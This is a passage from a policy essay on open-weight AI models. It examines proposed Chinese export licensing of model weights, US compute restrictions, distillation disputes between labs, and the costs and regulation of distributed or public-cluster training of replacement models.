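| Published weights | A licence, which the ministry promises to grant almost immediately |
| A copy on overseas cloud machines that the developer owns | A licence, possibly automatic |
| A copy on a customer's overseas machines | An ordinary licence |

The proposed controls would not cover technology that is already public, so people could keep using K3, and hosts could keep offering it, without asking the Chinese government. Baseten, though, had K3's weights before the public release. Under the controls, Moonshot would probably need a licence before giving a host early access to a similar model.

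Selling access to a closed model would be easier than publishing an open one, because only publishing would require a licence. The extra paperwork might be just a short form, but it would give a developer already tempted to close its flagship model another reason to do so.

The promised automatic licence wouldn't apply to technologies on the prohibited list. These include AI that generates and disguises malicious code, if it meets the draft's technical thresholds and could attack targets such as critical infrastructure or core government systems. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the criteria also cover self-replication and escaping from sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers test software. A developer could still publish a very large model that falls below these thresholds. If a model's hacking abilities put it on the prohibited list, the developer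 would have to reduce them or keep the weights in China.

### How automatic an automatic licence would be

The ministry describes the process as *ji bao ji chu*, roughly "report and export at once". There is no procedure for automatic technology licences yet. Colville compares the process with the system for imported goods, where automatic approval usually takes ten working days. A two-week delay would make little difference to open models that are already at least four months behind the closed frontier.

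A longer delay would matter more. In 2025, China disrupted the supply of rare earths by processing ordinary export licences slowly, without banning exports. Colville expects open releases to continue and thinks the government mainly wants to monitor them, but he points out that the draft would give ministries the power to delay or block China's best open AI technology. Before the draft, they could already have pressed companies informally, and Webster had no doubt that the government could stop a release. A licensing system would make such intervention routine and give officials a list of models to consider.

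A developer would also find it hard to escape the controls by moving abroad. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese startup that had relocated to Singapore, but a Chinese security review led the companies to reverse the deal. ChinaTalk expects the new controls to give the government a simpler way to stop such sales.

### What is already in force

The licence requirement, the ban and the automatic licence are still proposals, but since October 16 Chinese companies have had to register with the Ministry of Commerce before they export any of the 40 technologies. They must also register exports that they had already started but not finished. Companies must decide for themselves whether a technology qualifies. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a registration requirement.

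Registration covers the transfer or licensing of Chinese technology to people abroad. An open-weight licence lets people everywhere use a model, so publishing one probably counts. DeepSeek and MiniMax apparently thought so. On October 22, a social media account of China's state broadcaster announced that both had registered and completed open releases, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. This is a state outlet's account of a state policy, and it doesn't mention anyone who had difficulties. Still, it means two important developers could publish within a week of the new requirement.

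The rules might extend to DeepInfer, a system for running models faster and more cheaply that DeepSeek published four days after the announcement. DeepInfer isn't a model, but the draft covers technology for speeding up inference. It supports a DeepSeek model that was then the most used on OpenRouter, and Colville thinks there is a case for requiring a licence, though that depends on whether officials would accept OpenRouter's ranking. Technology that is already public would be exempt, which ChinaTalk notes also gives companies an incentive to release theirs sooner, before the final rules arrive.

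The consultation closed on November 15. Two days later, *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, defended the proposals without mentioning a final version. No revised catalogue appears to have followed by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated December 3, still treats the controls as a proposal, although the law firm may have written the article during the consultation. Registration remains compulsory until a revised catalogue takes effect, and there is no deadline for that.

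Developers have already adjusted. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent removed some cyber functions from Hy4 before releasing it in November and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Some of these companies probably had their own reasons. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models were approaching the point where their hacking abilities could do real harm, and Z.ai's security reviews came two months before the draft.

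These changes fit what Webster had suggested in August. He doubted that Beijing would restrict open models for fear of dissidents using them, since it already monitors its citizens' communications closely. He thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests were more likely to prompt restrictions. He also thought the government wanted both openness and control and hadn't decided how to balance them. The draft sets a provisional balance, with quick licences for most restricted models and none for the most capable hacking tools.

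### American rules on published weights

The United States came close to controlling weights too, but with a broader exemption for open ones. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, from January 2025, would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 1e26 FLOP. It exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the strongest open one, because restricting their export would have achieved little. The release of a more powerful open model could therefore have exempted more closed models.

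The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. Its AI Action Plan that July encouraged American developers to release open models. A year later, the administration was considering sanctions on Chinese labs, which could make it risky for American companies to use those labs' models even if the weights stayed online. The government also kept power over AI exports after the repeal, as the directive on Fable 5 showed in June 2026. But no such directive could recall published weights, so a government that wants to keep weights from spreading has to act before they are released.

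An American rule requiring permission to publish weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In the 1990s, the government required licences to export encryption software, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued because this prevented him from publishing his source code. A panel of federal appeals judges ruled in his favour in 1999, but the court withdrew the decision for a rehearing, and the government then relaxed its rules. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument for protecting weights is harder to make. Researchers learn from them, but nobody can read them like a program, and the government could argue that it was regulating what a model does rather than what its developer says. A Chinese company abroad would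 have little claim to this protection, although Americans might claim a right to receive its weights.

### Chips in other countries

The newest American rule limits the computing power Chinese companies can use for future models, but doesn't restrict publication. American export controls already kept the best Nvidia chips out of China, but Chinese companies could rent them in data centres elsewhere. Since November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department's rule has covered certain overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing power remotely to companies with headquarters in China. VOA, the American broadcaster, reports that some operators already providing this service must get permission by February 17, 2027, to continue. The department will decide case by case, so the rule doesn't yet cut off access completely.

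Unlike the Chinese draft, this rule is in force, and it may already be affecting releases. Reuters reported on November 26 that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected that month, was behind schedule. One unnamed source said the restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule probably doesn't explain the whole delay. Z.ai should have finished most of the pretraining for a November release before the 19th, unless it lost access to chips in advance or had trouble with a later stage.

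A person familiar with Moonshot's operations warned that if the company lost all its overseas computing power, it might go more than a year between major releases instead of about six months. A company's newest model is on average three months old if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every year. Moonshot's average distance from the frontier would therefore grow by about three months, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. Users would notice less if other developers released models in between. Four companies that each released one strong model a year could still provide a new one every three months.

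Some Chinese companies depend on foreign chips more than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on its Ascend chips. The reported delay to GLM-5.5 suggests this work hasn't yet made Z.ai independent of American hardware. Triolo considers 2027 the critical year for finding out whether Chinese chips can support long training runs at close to the performance of the leading Western developers.

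Kyle Chan, of Brookings, expects the rule to widen the gap between Chinese and American labs in the near term and to make the Chinese industry harder to restrict later. For the next year or two, people who use Chinese models may have to wait longer for a strong open release. If Huawei's chips eventually work well enough, though, the American government will have less power to interrupt the supply, and the Chinese government's decisions will matter even more.

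### How much open models learn from closed ones

Some open models may also depend on the labs they are supposed to compete with, through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers. This is cheap compared with pretraining. A million answers of 10,000 tokens each, or 10 billion tokens in total, would cost $250,000 at the $25 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 5. That is less than 5% of what DeepSeek said it spent on V3's final training run.

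The labs' terms forbid customers from using their models' outputs this way. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had detected and stopped unauthorized distillation by several Chinese developers, including Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and Moonshot. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked some of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

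Moonshot had previously told Chinese media that K3's improvements came from changes to its architecture and not from distillation. That doesn't necessarily contradict the labs' accusations. Someone at Moonshot could have collected Claude's answers without the company using them for K3, or the answers could have contributed much less than the new architecture did. The labs can see what an account asked for but not what its owner did with the answers, so their evidence is better on whether people collected outputs than on how much those outputs improved K3. The labs also compete with Moonshot and have asked the government for help against distillation, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

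A lab can close suspicious accounts, slow down unusually heavy users or hide the reasoning that leads to an answer. Hiding the reasoning removes much of what a student model could learn, because worked solutions are more useful for training than final results. None of these measures can fully prevent a developer from training on the lab's answers. The developer can spread its questions over many accounts, and any answer given to an honest customer could also serve as a training example.

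Chan thinks action against distillation will affect some Chinese labs sooner than limits on computing power will. These labs use other models' outputs mainly in post-training, which they repeat for each intermediate release, while they need huge amounts of computing power mainly to pretrain a new flagship. The two policies could therefore reinforce each other, since action against distillation would make existing base models harder to improve while the limits on computing power delayed new ones.

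None of this affects existing copies of K3, but the next open model is less certain. If its developer relies on distillation, a frontier lab can slow the developer down by guarding its outputs better or by keeping its strongest model private, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Open developers could instead distill one another's models, which anyone can query without an account, but that won't take them past the best open model. They would need their own ideas, data and computing power to keep up with the closed frontier, and K3 is some evidence that Moonshot has good ideas of its own.

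### Closing or narrowing at the top

The supply of open weights seems to have narrowed in 2026, not ended. Companies are holding back a few of their largest models and removing some hacking abilities from others, but they continue to publish. China's ministries have promised easy licences for open releases, and DeepSeek and MiniMax took only days to meet the one requirement now in force. The American government has made training harder for Chinese companies but has not forbidden anyone to publish weights.

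Most current users would be unaffected if this continued, because the small models that people download most often are far below China's proposed limit of 2 trillion parameters. Few organizations could run the largest models anyway. In September 2026, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the largest would need 5,000 gigabytes of memory for its weights alone. That would take at least 63 H100 chips, which would cost about $1.1 million a year at the price Hyperstack charged for K3. If Alibaba kept such a model closed, hosts could not sell access to it at a lower price, but hardly anyone could have run it independently.

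Security teams might notice the change sooner. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to decipher an attacker's code after closed models had refused. Developers say they are improving their models' defensive skills while reducing the offensive ones, but understanding an attack often requires much of the same knowledge as planning one. A future open model trained this way might therefore attempt the same work but do it badly.

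The narrowing could also become more severe without any new decision. Two trillion parameters is close to the top of the range now but may be ordinary in a few years. The Ministry of Commerce has said it will promptly remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, which would keep the controls near the frontier as models grow. If it is slow, the controls will cover more of the models people use, and the speed of those "automatic" licences will matter much more.

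Under the Chinese draft, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai would all have to apply to the same ministries for licences. Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI wouldn't, so there would still be some open models even if China refused every application. But the frontier labs would feel less pressure, because the remaining open models would take longer to catch up with each new closed one.

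## What distributed training could supply if releases stopped

Distributed training should matter most if all developers stopped releasing open-weight models near the frontier. People would keep the files they already have, hosts would keep offering them, and small open models might still appear, but outsiders could get a better model only by training one.

### How far the old models would fall behind

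What follows is arithmetic, not a forecast. Assume that the best closed models keep gaining about 15 points a year on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, close to their recent pace, and that the last open model is four months behind when releases stop. Four months of progress is 5 points. From then on, the open model stands still:

| Time since the last leading open release | Lag | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
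| None | 4 months | 5 |
| Six months | 10 months | 12.5 |
| One year | 16 months | 20 |
| Two years | 28 months | 35 |

The gap may start wider than this. Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points in early 2026, which would grow to 23 after a year. By comparison, 13 points separate Llama 2 70B from the original GPT-4.

Post-training the old model would close part of the gap. If it added 4 points over the first year, the gap would be 16 points instead of 20. The gains would probably be uneven, since INTELLECT-2 barely improved on its base model, while Pluralis's small biomedical model more than doubled its success rate on one narrow task.

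A group could also continue pretraining the last openly released model to update its knowledge. Training DeepSeek-V3 on another 14.8 trillion tokens would take 3.3e24 FLOP, the same as its original pretraining. This is less compute than training a larger model from scratch would take, but the group would have to keep the old model's size and design.

### What a replacement would cost

A replacement doesn't have to match the frontier to be useful. A reasonable target is 2e25 FLOP, about what the largest Chinese model had used by October 2026 and more than three times the estimate for Kimi K2.5. If each H100-class chip performs 4e14 useful operations per second and the run lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds), it needs

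2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 5,800 chips,

or 13.9 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that comes to $28 million.

Chips have become more expensive than that. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. In April, the middle half of these contracts cost between $2.10 and $2.70 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. At $2.40 an hour, the run would cost $33 million.

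Prices have probably risen further. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that in November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. Someone who originally paid $2 might now pay $4, and at that rate the run would cost $56 million. The $4 figure is a high estimate, because Kress was describing the top of the range and Nvidia likes investors to know that its old chips hold their value.

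Getting the chips for only 100 days could also be difficult. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s, which can be rented without a long commitment, as sold out from February to April 2026. A group that had to rent 5,800 chips for a full year would pay about $120 million, probably with a quarter of it in advance. After training, it could use the chips for experiments or to serve the finished model. It could instead rent about 1,600 chips and train for the whole year. That would bring the cost back to $33 million, but the model would arrive almost nine months later, by which time the frontier would have gained another 11 points.

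These sums are small for a frontier lab. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, or $33 million about every seven hours. Much of that presumably went to serving customers and to research. The $33 million for a replacement covers only the final training run, and a new group would also have to pay for staff, data, trial runs and mistakes.

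One replacement model wouldn't be enough. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has recently grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the group would need 1e26 FLOP for a model a year later and 5e26 the year after that to stay equally far behind in compute. Better chips and algorithms would reduce the cost of reaching any given level of ability, but the labs would benefit from them too.

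### What spreading out the run adds to the bill

Distributed training needs more compute than centralized training to produce an equally good model. The table applies the efficiency formula from Epoch AI's figures, in which every eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the compute needed by 1.5. The experiments behind the formula used at most eight nodes, so the last two rows are much less certain.

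| How the group trains the model | Compute (FLOP) | H100s for 100 days | Cost at $2.40 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 2e25 | 5,800 | $33 million |
| Four clusters over the internet | 2.6e25 | 7,600 | $44 million |
| Twenty small data centres | 3.6e25 | 10,400 | $60 million |
| 10,000 nodes | 1.2e26 | 35,000 | $200 million |

Startups working on distributed training had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, according to Kryś and colleagues. At $2.40 an hour, that would have paid for four final runs in an ordinary cluster, but not for one distributed across 10,000 nodes. The startups were aiming for models at the level of OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025, Kryś and colleagues report, but no distributed run has come near that level.

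The costs in the table assume that everyone pays market rent. People who already own idle machines would pay only for electricity. If a gaming card does a sixth of an H100's work and draws 450 watts, matching one H100 costs about 40 cents an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the 10,000-node run would use about $34 million of electricity. That is slightly more than it would cost to rent the single cluster, but thousands of people would each pay a small part through their own electricity bills, so nobody would have to raise the whole sum in advance.

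The run would need about 210,000 of these cards running continuously. Across 10,000 nodes, that is 21 cards per node, so most owners would have to join groups that share one copy of the model, as Pluralis's participants do. Alternatively, each node could train different experts from a mixture-of-experts model. Epoch AI lists two research projects that tried this, but nobody has used it for a model of this size.

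### Whether the growth can continue

Epoch AI found that the compute behind the largest distributed training projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. In December 2025, frontier models used about 1,000 times more compute than these projects. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and distributed runs would catch up around the middle of 2031.

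Unless a much larger run has gone unreported, distributed training fell far behind that pace in 2026. Epoch AI put the largest runs of late 2025 at up to 6e23 FLOP, so 20-fold growth would have meant a run of about 1.2e25 FLOP a year later. Covenant-72B used 4.8e23, and Pluralis's runs later in the year were much smaller. Records tend to come in jumps, so a single large run in 2027 could restore the trend.

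To see how far networks could grow, Epoch AI compared them with Folding@home, the Bitcoin network and the world's stock of AI chips.

Epoch AI puts Folding@home's peak at 2.43e18 FLOP per second, twice the figure Long uses. Running at that rate for 100 days would produce about 2e25 FLOP, so in theory volunteers have already assembled enough machines to train the replacement.

The comparison overstates what distributed training could do. Volunteers joined in unusual numbers during the Covid pandemic, and their computers could work on separate parts of a simulation. Kryś and colleagues warn against applying the raw speed to AI training because the work is very different. They count about 280,000 graphics chips at the peak, which supplied 94% of the total speed. If these chips had achieved 30% of their nominal speed in training, as Epoch AI assumes for a frontier data centre, the run would have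 used 5.9e24 FLOP. The efficiency formula gives a penalty of about 11.5 for 280,000 nodes, so the model would have been about as good as one trained in a single cluster with 5.1e23 FLOP, slightly less than MBZUAI used for its 65-billion-parameter K2. Gaming cards are several times faster now than in 2020, so a volunteer effort of the same size would do better today, but probably still not well enough to replace a leading open model.

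Bitcoin gives a much higher limit. Epoch AI valued the network's infrastructure at about $30 billion by multiplying its size by one mining company's cost of adding capacity. The same money would build a data centre of roughly a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3e27 FLOP. If that training were spread over 10,000 nodes, the sixfold penalty would make it equivalent to 5e26 FLOP in an ordinary cluster, about the estimated training compute of Grok 4. But mining machines can't train models, so investors would have to pay for new infrastructure without earning coins they could sell at once, as miners do. A company that raised $30 billion for AI would have good reason to build the gigawatt data centre instead of a distributed network.

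Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s worldwide at the end of 2025, with less than 2% of them in the largest data centre. An ordinary replacement run would need about one in 2,700 of these. The stock has grown quickly since then, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of another 2 million, as Google TPUs, in the third quarter of 2026. But the total is a poor guide to how many chips are idle. When on-demand H100s have sold out and customers will pay twice the old rate to keep theirs, anyone with a spare one can easily rent it out. A network would have to match that price, find owners who care about more than the money, or make do with gaming cards that few businesses want to rent.

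From the first two comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that the networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger and train models with 50 to 5,000 times more compute, and that the rapid growth could last three to six years. But at 20-fold growth a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years. Distributed runs would then reach their limit, about 3e27 FLOP, while frontier training, growing fivefold a year, would be at nearly 5e28, more than ten times as much.

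Epoch AI thinks distributed runs are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade, and that their lower efficiency would put them at a disadvantage even if they did. It is more hopeful about models some way behind the frontier, because small developers also benefit from better algorithms and chips.

The replacement belongs in that second group, but it is still far beyond existing networks. At the speed estimated earlier for Covenant-72B's network, 2e25 FLOP would take more than ten years. The efficiency formula implies that finishing in 100 days would require about 3,200 participants with eight data-centre chips each, almost 190 times as many participants as contributed to an average Covenant round.

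### Public clusters

A government or university can train a replacement without solving any of these problems. In September 2025, two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus together with its training data and code. They trained the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

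Training Apertus took 13 times as much compute as Covenant-72B and nearly twice as much as DeepSeek-V3. Its developers used Alps, a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. The initiative behind Apertus had access to over 20 million chip-hours a year on Alps, and a 2e25 FLOP run needs 13.9 million. So at least one public machine could already train a replacement of that size, if other scientists were willing to wait their turn.

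Compute was not enough to make Apertus a leading model. In its developers' tests, the base model did about as well as Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had trained on a similar amount of text and released more than a year earlier. Apertus was clearly weaker than DeepSeek-V3. The Swiss team included more than 1,000 languages and left out data from websites that had opted out of AI training. Both choices serve the public, but they probably lowered the model's scores on English tests.

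The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, gets more out of less compute. It released the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 in November 2025 after training it on about 6 trillion tokens, using roughly 1.2e24 FLOP. Ai2 reported that the reasoning version came close to Alibaba's Qwen3 model of the same size, which was trained on about six times as much text. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to Ai2's open models over five years. That is about $30 million a year for all expenses, including staff, which is slightly less than the replacement's final training run would cost.

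Nathan Lambert's ATOM Project argues that the United States needs to spend much more, and calls for American labs that build open models with at least 10,000 leading chips each. At H100 prices of $2.40 an hour, one such lab's chips would cost about $210 million a year. The lab could train the replacement on them in two months, then use them for experiments and the next model for the rest of the year. The plan is still a proposal, whereas Apertus and OLMo are finished models, but a rich country could afford that sum.

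Public projects are therefore ahead of distributed ones in both compute and quality. They also publish more than DeepSeek or Moonshot does, usually including the data. But each depends on a few funders. A new government could cut the money or give the chips to another field, and a public body might refuse to train a model that its ministers dislike. Having projects in several countries reduces this risk, as it does for commercial releases.

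### Whether the same rules would cover distributed runs

If governments had stopped the releases, a distributed network would probably face the same rules as any other developer. A ban on publishing models above some level of capability would apply to whoever published one, no matter how many people owned the computers. Covenant AI, Prime Intellect and Pluralis are companies with known founders, so officials would know whom to contact. They could also order Hugging Face to remove a model.

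A network that never released its weights, as Pluralis proposes, might avoid a rule about publishing weights, but whoever sold access to the model could still be subject to a rule about offering services.

Limits on training compute normally apply to the total used for a model, wherever the chips are. A distributed run could exceed a limit that a single-cluster run would not, because it needs more computation to get the same result. Suppose a government required a licence above 1e26 FLOP. Training the replacement would take 2e25 FLOP in one cluster, far below the limit, but 1.2e26 FLOP across 10,000 nodes, which is above it. A regulator could correct for this by testing what a model can do, but only after the organizer had finished training it.

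Export rules might apply even before release. In a run like Covenant-72B, every participant holds the current version of the model. If the participants live in different countries, the organizer is sending unfinished weights abroad from the first day. Whether a ministry would treat this as an export depends on the wording of the rule. An organizer who published every checkpoint could argue that the weights were already public.

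Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, argue in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* that governments could still keep track of frontier training. They can follow chip purchases, and cloud providers know which customers rent large amounts of computing power. If the providers shared this information, a developer couldn't hide a run by dividing it among several of them. This argument is strongest for companies that split a run between large data centres, but it also works for a network like Covenant's, where about 20 participants each brought at least eight expensive chips.

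Thousands of gaming computers would be much harder to find than a large data centre. Epoch AI notes that distributed projects limit which models regulators can control if enforcement depends on training taking place in large data centres. Kryś and colleagues describe how a developer might also divide a run into pieces small enough to avoid attention. Authorities could look for machines that regularly exchange large amounts of data, but INTELLECT-1's nodes exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and an organizer could make the intervals longer and less regular. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues thought that work on identifying cloud customers and monitoring their workloads was moving too slowly to deal with these methods. According to Transformer, reinforcement learning adds to the difficulty because the machines need to communicate even less.

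Secrecy would limit the network's size, however, because an organizer who needs thousands of strangers has to advertise, publish software and usually promise payment, all of which officials can read. A small group that trusts its members could stay hidden more easily but would have less computing power. A criminal organization that only wanted to adapt an existing model would need far fewer machines and would not have to recruit strangers.

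Governments could also act on the supply of chips. Kryś and colleagues stress that the new methods reduce the data that machines exchange but not the computation required. Export controls on chips would therefore still limit what a network could train. The researchers suggest that controls might also cover memory speed and the equipment that connects chips within a machine, because both still matter when the connections between sites are slow.

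All of these measures would work best if the main governments agreed on them. If only one country banned open releases, its residents would have to leave a distributed run, but the organizer could move and the other participants could continue. A public cluster in another country could also continue openly.

### What pooling adds to a public cluster

Where a suitable public cluster is available, pooling thousands of small computers adds very little. The cluster can train a better model with the same amount of computation, and its operators don't have to check strangers' work.

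Connecting several public clusters is more promising. Four universities or governments might each be able to spare 1,900 chips for 100 days, even if none could spare 5,800. By the efficiency formula, training together would take about 30% more computation than using one cluster, but if one partner withdrew, the others could continue more slowly. The low-communication methods developed for volunteer networks let them use ordinary connections rather than lay new fibre, which costs about $60,000 per kilometre in Epoch AI's estimate for a much larger network. At that rate, joining two sites 500 km apart could cost $30 million, nearly as much as the training run.

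Pooling can also bring in data that a single cluster would never receive. Kryś and colleagues think distributed training may have an advantage here over the usual approach, because the owners of private records can train on them without handing them over. Hospitals in several countries, for example, could keep patients' records on their own machines and exchange only changes to the model. They would need additional protection, since those changes can reveal something about the records. The resulting medical model might be better than any of the hospitals could train alone, even with access to a public cluster.

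A distributed network could matter much more where no public cluster is available. Many countries have no large AI supercomputer, and those that do may reject a project because it is controversial or comes from outsiders. A distributed run doesn't need a minister's approval or a single large grant. But its organizers would have to recruit many more participants than any network has so far, pay or persuade them to stay for months, and then do it again for the next generation of models. Until someone does this, people without access to a cluster would usually get a better model by improving an old open-weight model than by training a new one together.
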